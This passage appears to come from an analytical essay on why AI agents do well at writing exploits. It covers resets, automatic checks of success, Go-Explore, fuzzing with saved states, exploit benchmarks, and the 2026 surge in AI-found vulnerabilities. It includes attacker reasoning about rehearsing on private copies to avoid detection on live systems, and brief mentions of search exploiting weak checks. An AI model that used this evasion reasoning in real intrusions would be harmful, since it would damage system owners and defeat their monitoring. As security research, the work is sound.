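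**Randomised memory layout.** Most operating systems place a program's code and data at random addresses each time it starts, so an exploit that relies on a particular address can work on one run and crash on the next. The missing property is observability, because the agent can copy the program but cannot see the target's layout. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this and other standard defences. They gave agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and in the kernel (core) of the Linux operating system. With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. When the researchers repeated those successful cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21. Four of the five other models succeeded in none.

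Randomisation was only one of the defences, so it cannot account for the whole drop. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, with various protections in place. They built more than 40 working ones across six scenarios. The hardest scenario had randomised memory and several other defences, and GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours. Heelan cautions that QuickJS is far simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox.

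In such cases a fixed list of inputs, like the one for Super Mario World, no longer carries over from the copy, but a method that first works out the layout and adapts to it still does. Cheng and colleagues report a test on V8 that runs each exploit under several random layouts, so that an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of 41 flaws. Models have improved since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 63% success rate for that model on the easier tasks against current software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

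Some flaws appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, and the attacker may not control which finishes first. The same attack can then give different results, even if the agent knows the code and settings perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite this as one reason kernel flaws are so hard to exploit, along with other running programs that keep changing the memory. Mythos Preview succeeded in 12 of the 193 kernel cases and GPT-5.5 in 22. OpenAI left precise timing out of EVMbench.

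An exploit that works on 20% of runs on a faithful copy should work at about the same rate on the original. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success, but an attacker who gets only one attempt has a 20% chance. Agents can sometimes raise the rate. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 bug whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and for which Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time.

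**Undocumented settings.** A deterministic program can still behave differently depending on its version, its configuration and how the developers compiled it, so the agent may have copied the wrong variant. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an input crashed a version of V8 built for finding bugs but caused only a harmless error in the release version. GPT-5.4 had to find another way to trigger the underlying flaw before it could exploit the release version. This problem only slightly weakens the comparison with games when the settings are standard or the agent can discover them. When they are unusual and hidden, an exploit that works on the copy may not work on the target.

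**Private code.** People can copy a program without seeing its source code if the owner distributes the compiled version, which is the form a computer runs. They can buy it and test it as often as they like, although it is harder to read than source code. In Huang and colleagues' collection, 21% of the contracts were available only in compiled form. Xiao and colleagues expect private software to receive more scrutiny as agents get better at working out what compiled code does.

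Outsiders can't copy the whole of a service that runs only on its owner's computers. They may be able to copy public components that the service uses, but they have to explore the rest on the live system. Heelan regards this as a separate kind of problem, because a wrong action inside someone else's network can get the agent detected and expelled. The comparison with games therefore mostly fails for outsiders. The owner can still copy everything, and so can an agent that the owner gives access to its internal systems.

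Even a complete copy of a service's code and stored data omits the people who use it. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook uses bots in place of users in WW, a test system that runs on the same hundreds of millions of lines of code as the real platform. Some bots learn by trial and error to act as scammers, while others follow fixed rules as their potential victims. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", the extent to which a test uses the real software, from "end user realism", the extent to which the bots behave like people.

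WW simulates the platform very realistically, but the realism of its users depends on a model of human behaviour, so there is still a reality gap. A bug in how the code handles friend requests would carry over from WW to the live platform, but a scam that fools the bots might not fool a person. This gap matters because, by the company's analysis, up to a quarter of the platform's most serious bugs arose from interactions between users.

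## Speed, resets and automatic checks of success

An exact copy of a program is useful to an agent because the agent can fail on it any number of times. The agent gains more from failing when it can try again quickly, return to the point where it went wrong, and have another program check whether it succeeded.

### Karpathy's and Wei's conditions

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed these requirements for an environment in which an AI can "practice" a job (quoted in Willison, 2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that the agent can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. In his view, the best predictor of whether a neural network can learn a job well is whether a program can verify the result.

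Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, covers the last condition in more detail. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. Other tasks are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and Wei lists five properties that matter:

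1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

All five items on Wei's list describe the check, and none mentions resets. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment, but some tasks are easy to verify and impossible to reset. Everyone can see within seconds whether a demolition crew has brought a tower down as planned, but the crew cannot put the tower back up and try again. Karpathy's list, unlike Wei's, covers this case.

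The evidence that these conditions drive progress is suggestive at best. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. In an April 2026 post, which Willison reproduces, Karpathy gave two reasons for AI's dramatic progress at restructuring code and finding vulnerabilities. One was that a program can check the results. The other was that businesses pay more for this kind of work, so AI companies put most of their effort into it. Some of software's lead over other fields may therefore be due to money.

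### Training, and search during a task

The conditions matter at two times, the first of which is training. By December 2025, Karpathy was calling one form of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a major new stage in making language models. In this form, a program scores the model's attempts at tasks such as maths and code puzzles. Resets let the model attempt the same puzzle repeatedly from the same starting point, so a difference in score reflects what the model did. Fast attempts allow more adjustments to the model in the same time. Karpathy observed that models had picked up general strategies this way, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

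During a task, the model stays the same and uses trial and error to find one good answer. Willison describes an example from March 2026. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the shopping platform Shopify, had an AI agent speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. The agent ran about 120 experiments. A benchmark measured the speed of each version, and 974 unit tests, small automatic checks of individual functions, showed whether a change had broken anything. Willison thinks the effort would have been impossible without the tests. In this kind of work, a reset means throwing away an edit. The final version was 53% faster on the benchmark, although hundreds of people had been improving the code for 20 years.

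A search of this kind doesn't have to produce a general skill. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, checks them, and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. An answer that solves only this problem is still a success, just as an exploit only has to work on its target.

How far the comparison with games extends depends on whether a model is training or searching during a task. Training needs the conditions to hold only where the model practises, and the model can then use what it has learned on systems that nobody can reset. Search during a task needs them to hold on the target itself or on a copy of it.

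In both cases the check also determines which unintended solutions succeed. The sorting program that returned an empty list passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. Wei's fourth property was missing, and more speed would not have helped, because a faster search finds such a gap sooner.

### A lock with eight steps

A simple lock shows how much each condition contributes. The lock opens after eight correct steps in order, and each step has ten options. If the agent gets no feedback until the last step, it has to try whole sequences. There are 100 million (10⁸) of these, and on average it will try about half before finding the right one.

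Now suppose a light comes on after each correct step, and a wrong choice leaves the earlier steps in place. The agent can solve one step at a time, with at most ten trials for each, so it needs at most 80 trials, and 44 on average.

This reduction in steps depends on the light as well as on keeping progress. Without the light, an agent that can save and restore the lock's position can't tell which positions are worth saving. It still avoids re-entering the start of every sequence, which cuts the worst case from 800 million single steps to about 111 million, but that is far too many to enter by hand.

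If the light works but every wrong choice sends the lock back to the start, the agent can re-enter the steps it already knows and continue from there. As long as nothing is random, it still needs at most 80 attempts. Replaying the known steps therefore works as well as a reset but takes longer, because the repetition raises the total from 80 steps to 360.

Saved states help much more when steps can fail at random. Suppose each known step works only half the time and a failure sends the lock back to the start. To reach the eighth step, the agent needs seven steps in a row to work, which happens once in 2⁷ = 128 attempts on average. With a saved state, it can start at the eighth step every time. It has to return there many times, because the correct option also fails half the time, so one failure doesn't rule an option out. If the agent tries each of the ten options five times, it has a 3%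 chance of missing the correct one. That takes 50 attempts with a saved state and about 6,400 without one.

Unreliable steps matter much less when a failure does not undo earlier progress. If a failed step leaves the lock where it was, the agent can try again, and it reaches the eighth step after 14 tries on average.

The idea is old. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries, but about 500 are enough if each dial clicks at its correct setting. To show the value of saved work, Simon described two watchmakers who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption, while the other builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the current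 group. With a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon undercounted the second watchmaker's work.

### Go-Explore

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player may have to perform hundreds of precise actions between rewards, and programs that had mastered other Atari games did badly at it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, blamed this partly on what they call derailment. A typical learning program explores by adding random actions to what it already does. The longer the route to a promising place, the more likely one of these actions will throw the program off before it gets there.

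The Go-Explore method separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, picks one, returns to it with no random actions, and only then acts at random for up to 100 steps. It adds any new situation to the archive. To decide what counts as new, it shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that then look identical as the same situation. New-looking screens therefore serve as signs of progress, and the search can keep advancing for a long time without scoring a point.

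The game was deterministic during this phase, so the program could return to an earlier situation by replaying the stored actions. Restoring a saved state of the emulator did the same and reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. With random exploration and no neural network, the search completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, taking about 11 hours on average on one 22-core machine. Ecoffet and colleagues then used the best routes to train a neural network to handle some randomness. The network averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous record for a program.

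The search also found a little-known bug. A certain sequence of actions keeps the player in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each go on appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the level, the highest-scoring route used the bug, and the team had to filter those routes out before training. Unlike the collected anecdotes, this case shows how often a search thorough enough to finish the level also found the bug, but it covers only one game, in which the bug happened to be worth a lot of points.

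Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to a simulated robot arm in *First return, then explore*. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only if it succeeded. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. A standard learning method earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and after further training the arm succeeded in 99% of trials. Although the task is physical, the experiment was possible because the simulator is a program that can save and restore its state, which a real arm cannot do.

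The same paper shows that saved states are not essential. In another version of Go-Explore, a neural network learned to return to earlier situations without them. It averaged about 98,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,000 in Pitfall, a similar game. The version with saved states averaged about 1.7 million and 103,000. Both versions had extra information, such as the player's position, and both beat all earlier programs. They also differ in other ways, so the gap in scores does not isolate the effect of saved states.

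Unlike a fixed list of actions, the learned version can adjust when something goes slightly wrong on the way. But in some environments no strategy can reliably get back to an earlier state. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably gives a player two aces.

### The theory of resets

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves a general result about agents that can return to any state they have already seen. Its main theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with a set of candidate formulas for the total future reward that each action leads to under the best possible play, one of which is correct. The second, called coverability, is roughly that at each step one fixed mix of situations and actions adequately represents everything that any strategy could reach, which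 limits how often the agent can run into something entirely new.

Under these assumptions, the agent learns a strategy that is within a margin ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from constants and minor factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

H⁵ C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

where H is the number of steps in the task, C measures coverability (lower is easier) and N is the number of candidate formulas. The number of possible states does not appear, so the guarantee can hold even when there are far too many states to visit. The strategy that the agent ends up with does not need resets. It can practise with them and then act without them.

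The method uses resets to repeat the same action from the same state and average the results. Without resets, an agent in a large environment may see each state only once, so it can't easily tell a wrong estimate from bad luck. The agent at the unreliable lock had the same problem because a single failure did not rule out an option.

The theorem bounds the number of attempts but not the computing needed to choose them, which may be impractically large. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a second method that needs less computing, but it requires stronger assumptions, and its bound contains the 23rd power of the number of steps. For a task of eight steps, that factor alone is more than 10²⁰, far above the lock's 100 million sequences. Such bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to how long a real search would take. The theory supports the claim that resets help, but it doesn't prove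 that they are necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that, under the same assumptions, no method could match their main result without resets.

### Saved states in security testing

Security testers use saved states on ordinary software for the same purpose. Fuzzing, a common way to find bugs, uses a tool to feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. This works well for programs that read one file and stop, but servers are harder to test because they start slowly, keep running, and retain state from earlier connections. AFLNet, an older tool, requires its user to write a script that undoes the effects of each test, and it often runs fewer than ten tests per second.

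*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) runs the server inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and saves the state of the whole machine just before the first test input arrives. After each test, it restores only the parts of memory that have changed. It can also save a state partway through a conversation with the server and try many continuations from there, much as Go-Explore does in a game. Compared with AFLNet, it ran up to 300 times as many tests and reached up to 70% more code. It also crashed two servers in a standard test set that no earlier tool had crashed. Some of the gain came from replacing slow network connections with a faster imitation, rather than from resets.

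The two figures also show that more attempts bring diminishing returns. They are the best results on separate measures and may come from different servers, but running a hundred times as many tests clearly did not reach a hundred times as much code. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in practice a search finds the easy things first, so later attempts are less likely to succeed.

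Schumilo and colleagues also ran their tool on Super Mario Bros., where it solved most levels 10 to 30 times faster than an earlier fuzzing tool. With many copies running in parallel, it solved some levels in less time than one perfect playthrough would take. It also exploited a glitch to complete a level that the earlier tool's developers had believed unsolvable. The tool used the same mechanism for saving and restoring states to find a glitch in the game and bugs in real servers, which is direct evidence that this feature works in much the same way in both settings. However, the tool was not a general agent and had no understanding of Mario or servers.

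### Writing exploits

Heelan's QuickJS experiment from January 2026 shows what language models can do when all of Karpathy's conditions hold. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the zero-day flaw earlier. Since nobody had published an exploit for it, the agents had to work out how to use it by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They first turned the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory, then used this to achieve various goals, such as starting a shell, a program that accepts commands for the computer.

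Heelan ran agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, ten times each, with a limit of 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most scenarios took less than an hour.

The hardest scenario needed a higher limit. The agent had to write a given text to a file, although Heelan had removed every function for handling files from QuickJS and a sandbox blocked the usual shortcut of starting a shell. GPT-5.2 did it by chaining seven function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. The successful run used 50 million tokens and cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents running in parallel. The exploits all used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, and none broke a defence in a fundamentally new way.

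Heelan argues that automated search suits this work for two reasons. First, an agent can search for a solution without human help, because the environment is easy to build and the tools are well understood. The model also has to be good enough to learn from each result, or more tokens would only produce more noise. Second, checking an exploit is fast and accurate. An exploit lets someone do something the program should not allow, so the check is whether that happened. In one scenario, a checking program waited for a network connection from a shell. QuickJS cannot open connections or start other programs in normal use, so a connection meant that the exploit had worked.

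This check comes close to having four of Wei's five properties. It lacks the fifth because an exploit either works or fails, so the agents had to use the debugger to find signs of progress. Only the test for final success has to be supplied from outside, since a capable model can recognize partial progress itself, such as gaining control of one byte of memory.

In Heelan's experiment, spending more kept improving the results as the tasks got harder, and the budget ran out before the models reached the limit of their ability. Heelan concludes that a group's ability to develop exploits may soon be limited by the number of tokens it can afford rather than the number of hackers it employs. Heelan says nobody can know whether more tokens would also yield exploits for a large browser without spending them.

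Building the environment can also be much harder than it was for QuickJS. The programme of a 2026 conference held by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, includes a talk about reproducing published attacks. According to its summary, most public demonstrations of attacks do not work without repairs, almost always because of how the target is set up rather than the exploit. Agents that can write the exploit still fail because they never had a proper copy of the system to run it on. The speaker's solution is a tool that keeps repairing the copy until it works. The speaker also recommends counting an attack as successful only if it changes something observable on the target's side, because a success message from the server is not enough.

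### Live systems

An outsider attacking a live system usually can't reset it, and failures can have consequences. Suppose each attempt has a probability *d* of being noticed, and the defenders then shut the attacker out. The chance of making *n* attempts unnoticed is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 2%, the attacker has a 90% chance of making five attempts unnoticed, but only a 13% chance of making 100.

Detection also limits an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure gets the attacker shut out with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before being shut out is *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*), however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With *p* at one in a million and *d* at 2%, this is about one in 20,000. On a private copy, the attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

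A copy helps because the attacker can make the failed attempts where nobody is watching, so only the attempts on the live system count towards *n*. In the example of the lock with the lights, an agent working directly on the live lock needs 44 trials on average and has a 41% chance of making that many unnoticed. If it first works out the combination on a copy, it needs one trial on the live lock and has a 98% chance of staying unnoticed. Even an exploit that works on a fifth of its runs has a 93% chance of succeeding before anyone notices.

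Real detection is less regular than the formula assumes. Attempts are not independent, because many login systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords, while a method that has escaped notice once may well do so again. The value of *d* also depends on the action, since crashing a server attracts more attention than requesting a page. If a stealthier attacker lowers *d* from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of making 100 attempts unnoticed rises from 13% to 90%.

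The formula also assumes a single target. An attacker who does not care which system they break into can move on to another installation of the same software after being shut out of the first. Each installation is a fresh start, so a one-in-20,000 chance is worth taking if there are 100,000 installations. This stops working once defenders warn each other or the maintainers fix the flaw.

Sometimes no adequate copy of the target exists, as when it runs only on its owner's computers. Heelan lists four stages of an attack that an agent cannot fully work out in advance: breaking in, moving from one machine to another, keeping access, and taking data out. Heelan considers the QuickJS experiment much weaker evidence about these stages. Practice on other networks, which is one use of cyber ranges, can still help because a trained agent may need fewer attempts and attract less attention with each.

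An agent working for a system's owner has permission to be there, so nobody will throw it out for a failed attempt. But it can still take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting data that has no backup. Heelan gives the example of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. An agent doing their job cannot experiment freely, because deleting the live database would end its search for a solution, just as being caught would end an attack. Heelan therefore suggests watching this job for a sign of what agents can do without resets. If companies automate it with general-purpose models, the same models can probably also automate many of the hacking tasks done inside someone else's network. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had automated the job completely.

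## How many undiscovered flaws software contains

Fast retries and a reliable check help an agent only if the program has a flaw to find. In autumn 2026 a researcher found one in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely and that security experts have examined for decades. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenSSH should have rejected every password for some accounts, but it accepted any that was long enough. This happened only when OpenSSH ran with musl, a library of basic functions, and without a common login module. Alpine Linux had that combination, but Debian, Ubuntu and several other popular versions of Linux did not.

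### Why flaws accumulate

The OpenSSH flaw depended on how several parts were combined, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts. A program with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion possible configurations, so nobody can test them all. Developers mostly test what they expect users to do, and few users type an extremely long password. According to Hackaday, a five-year-old got into his father's Xbox account in 2014 by filling a password screen with spaces.

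The size of a program also affects how many flaws it has. In his Belfer Center essay, Schneier puts Windows 10 at about 50 million lines of code and argues that more complexity means more bugs, and so more vulnerabilities. Ordinary use never triggers most bugs, which is why software usually works and why its bugs can survive for years.

Only a small proportion of bugs are vulnerabilities. According to lecture slides from Colorado State University, an early version of the Firefox browser had 2.5 million lines of code and 24,027 known defects, or nearly ten per thousand lines. It had only 134 known vulnerabilities, or one per 19,000 lines, a figure researchers call the vulnerability density. A smaller program in the slides, with 227,000 lines, had a density eight times as high. These densities include only flaws that somebody has found, so they partly reflect how hard people have looked.

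Reading the code is not always enough to tell whether something is a vulnerability. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) defines a vulnerability by the owner's security policy, which may be unwritten. Its example is a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks. The server is working properly if the owner meant it to be public, but the same behaviour is a vulnerability if the owner meant it only for staff.

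### Exploits as programs

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* starts from the machine the programmer intended, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The real computer can be in vastly more states. Some represent states of the intended machine, and others are brief steps between those. Dullien calls the rest weird states, because they correspond to nothing the programmer intended. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state.

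A program in a weird state keeps running, but it applies its usual operations to memory contents they were never designed for. The attacker can influence what happens next by choosing the inputs, which in effect become instructions for a new computer. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine, and he defines an exploit as a program for it that breaks one of the intended machine's security properties. In Super Mario World, the game entered a weird state when Yoshi's tongue was left holding an empty slot, and Masterjun's later moves were a program for the resulting weird machine.

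Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone sends a password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The server is secure if an attacker can do no better than guess among about four billion possible passwords. Dullien writes two versions of it. One keeps the pairs in an array and searches it from the beginning. The other is designed to be faster and keeps them in linked lists, in which each pair is followed by the address of the next one. He then lets the attacker pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory, which is an unrealistically strong power.

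The linked-list version fails. The attacker stores and retrieves pairs until one of their own sits just before the victim's, then flips a bit so that an address points one cell too far. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password and the victim's password as the address of the next pair. When the attacker sends their own secret as a password, the server deletes this misread pair, which overwrites the victim's password with an address the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that address as a password and receives the victim's secret.

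The array version contains no addresses, so a flipped bit can change only a password or a secret. Dullien proves that an attacker who can't flip bits could achieve anything the bit-flipping attacker can, using at most 10,000 extra steps. The flip therefore raises the chance of guessing the password by at most about two in a million.

Proving that a program cannot be exploited requires specifying a security property and an attacker's powers, then showing that no input sequence lets that attacker break the property. The proof holds only for those powers. Dullien's proof, for example, does not cover an attacker who can flip two bits, and it assumes that the array version is secure when nobody tampers with its memory. He considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems. Experts have repeatedly dismissed memory errors as harmless until someone exploited them, as happened with the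 Apache web server.

On this account, a more complex program has more bugs and also gives an attacker more operations to use once a bug has put it into a weird state.

### Sparse or dense

In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Geer explains in *The Undiscovered* (2015) that the answer matters because fixing one flaw makes a real difference if a program has six, but almost none if it has 6,000. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones helps a lot. Geer thought they were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that years of searching can make flaws sparse in a single program, such as Chrome, but that the world has an enormous amount of code and it keeps changing.

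Spring goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws is effectively unlimited. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never leaking a password. The theorem does not establish his conclusion, because it does not show that any particular program has a flaw and it leaves room for proofs, like Dullien's, about individual programs. Spring's practical argument is stronger. Even a modest program with no network connection has far too many states for anyone to search them all, so without a proof nobody can be sure that the last flaw is gone.

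The best-known data come from the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), which analysed 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The group had developed nearly all of them itself. The zero-day flaws they used had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

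Ablon also measured how often other people independently found and published the group's flaws. The rate was 0.87% over a typical 90 days, 5.7% over a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Ablon points out that such low rates could mean either that flaws are dense or that each one is hard to find.

*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) notes that the collection is small and perhaps unusual. The collection also records only when a flaw became public, so it cannot show how often other secret groups had found the same flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery, with 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in its dataset discovered more than once. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, so no single rate applies to all software.

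### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Geer borrows the method from biologists, who mark and release the frogs they catch, then later check how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, a second team working independently finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found a quarter of the second team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, the total is 400. In symbols, N = n₁n₂/m = 100 × 80/20. Together the teams have found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain. Geer recommends a slightly adjusted formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives a total of 389.

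The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is not true of software. Suppose the program has 80 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw, so each finds about 40 of them, with 20 in common. The first team also finds 60 of the hard flaws, and the second finds 40. Because the hard flaws are so numerous, the teams will probably have none of those in common. The totals are again 100, 80 and 20, so the estimate is again 400, but the program has 10,080 flaws.

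More generally, suppose each flaw has a probability *p*₁ of being found by the first team and *p*₂ of being found by the second. The estimate then comes out at about

N × average(*p*₁) × average(*p*₂) / average(*p*₁*p*₂)

If the same flaws are easy for both teams to find, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. This is likely when both teams use the same AI model, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. If one team is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding mistakes in login rules, their lists will overlap less, and the estimate will be too high.

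Geer describes a partial remedy, taken from a 1993 Bell Labs study, of grouping flaws by difficulty and estimating the number in each group separately. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one searcher found. In the example, the searchers' findings would not overlap in the hard group, so it would have no estimate. Geer also suggests commissioning three or more independent tests of the same target.

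### The surge of 2026

Of the 207 exploits in Ablon's data, 39 were for Linux and 55 were for Microsoft products. Even before the recent AI tools, this was evidence against the common view that heavily searched programs such as the Linux kernel had few flaws left to find. The argument for that view was that, with so many skilled people looking, someone would already have found any flaw within reach.

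The 2026 results count against it much more strongly. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 vulnerabilities in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google staff had reported 401 of them. The database company Oracle fixed 1,449 in July, up from 309. According to Hackaday, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, after averaging around 100 a month in 2025.

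The public register of vulnerabilities, known as CVE, grew just as sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Forecasters had expected far fewer. In February, FIRST, an international body of security response teams, gave a central forecast of about 59,000 (*CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, Computer Weekly, 2026). By June, it had raised the forecast to about 66,000 (*AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, Help Net Security, 2026).

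Much of the growth came late in the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months, which implies about 40,000 more in the next eleven weeks.

Some of this growth comes from changes in record-keeping. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and some have been adding old flaws to the register. But VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the volume to AI-assisted searching, and record-keeping does not explain why Google had so many more flaws to fix in Chrome.

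Attackers use only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share VulnCheck calls stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Because the total has doubled, a stable share would still mean about twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones between January and mid-November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports nearly 500 for the first half of the year, so the pace seems to have risen since.

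Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one count by the other, because the number of entries grew partly for administrative reasons that do not affect the number of attacks. The low share also does not show that the other flaws are unusable, because an attacker needs only one way in and updates remove many flaws before anyone tries them.

A large number of AI findings also need careful checking. Anthropic gives selected researchers its strongest models to look for vulnerabilities, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By early November 2026 the company put the number found at 37,966, but its public ledger listed only 7,349. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown:

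| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic said the bottleneck was the people who check its findings. Maintainers have the same problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of these reports and had examined 34 by November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

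The backlog matters because an agent can use a reported flaw until someone fixes it. Some flaws will never be fixed. Clubic reports that VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer had stopped issuing updates.

### Can the supply run out?

The supply of flaws in any one program may still be finite. A second method from wildlife biology tests for this by removing animals instead of marking them. If a hunt catches 78 frogs and an equally thorough hunt a week later catches 57, the decline suggests that the pond originally held 78²/(78 − 57), or about 290. Geer proposes applying this method to security updates. A falling number of fixes would suggest that the flaws are running out, while a steady number would suggest that they are too dense for removal to matter. He cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which the rate of discovery declined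 over time.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004) found that flaws in two old operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, ran out much more slowly than those in an earlier study, where the average bug lasted 1.8 years. The method can only count flaws that someone has found.

Recent Firefox figures hint that searches are finding fewer flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Anthropic's models with its existing testing tools to find and fix 271 bugs for version 150. Hackaday counted almost 100 CVEs fixed in version 160. The supply of flaws may be shrinking, but the first figure counts bugs and the second counts entries in the CVE register, and Mozilla may not have searched equally hard each time. Microsoft's drop between October and November has the same problem. The poor yield from curl is better evidence that a small, well-searched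 program can have few serious flaws left, or at least few that current models can find. A stronger model could find more, as the two-search example shows, because earlier searches may have found only the easy flaws.

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language can remove whole types of flaw at once. Languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this in ordinary code, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when it attempts such an access.

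Ablon's data give a rough idea of how much this could help. Of the 207 exploits, 110 involved memory corruption and 41 involved other mistakes in handling memory, with some exploits in more than one group. But 67 involved logic errors, such as a missing check on who is allowed to log in, and a memory-safe language does little to prevent most of those. Both of the zero-days that agents found in smart contracts, described earlier, were logic errors. Rewriting software can also introduce new logic errors. Attackers also adapt to new defences, as the group in Ablon's study did around 2007 when it began exploiting a different kind of memory overflow.

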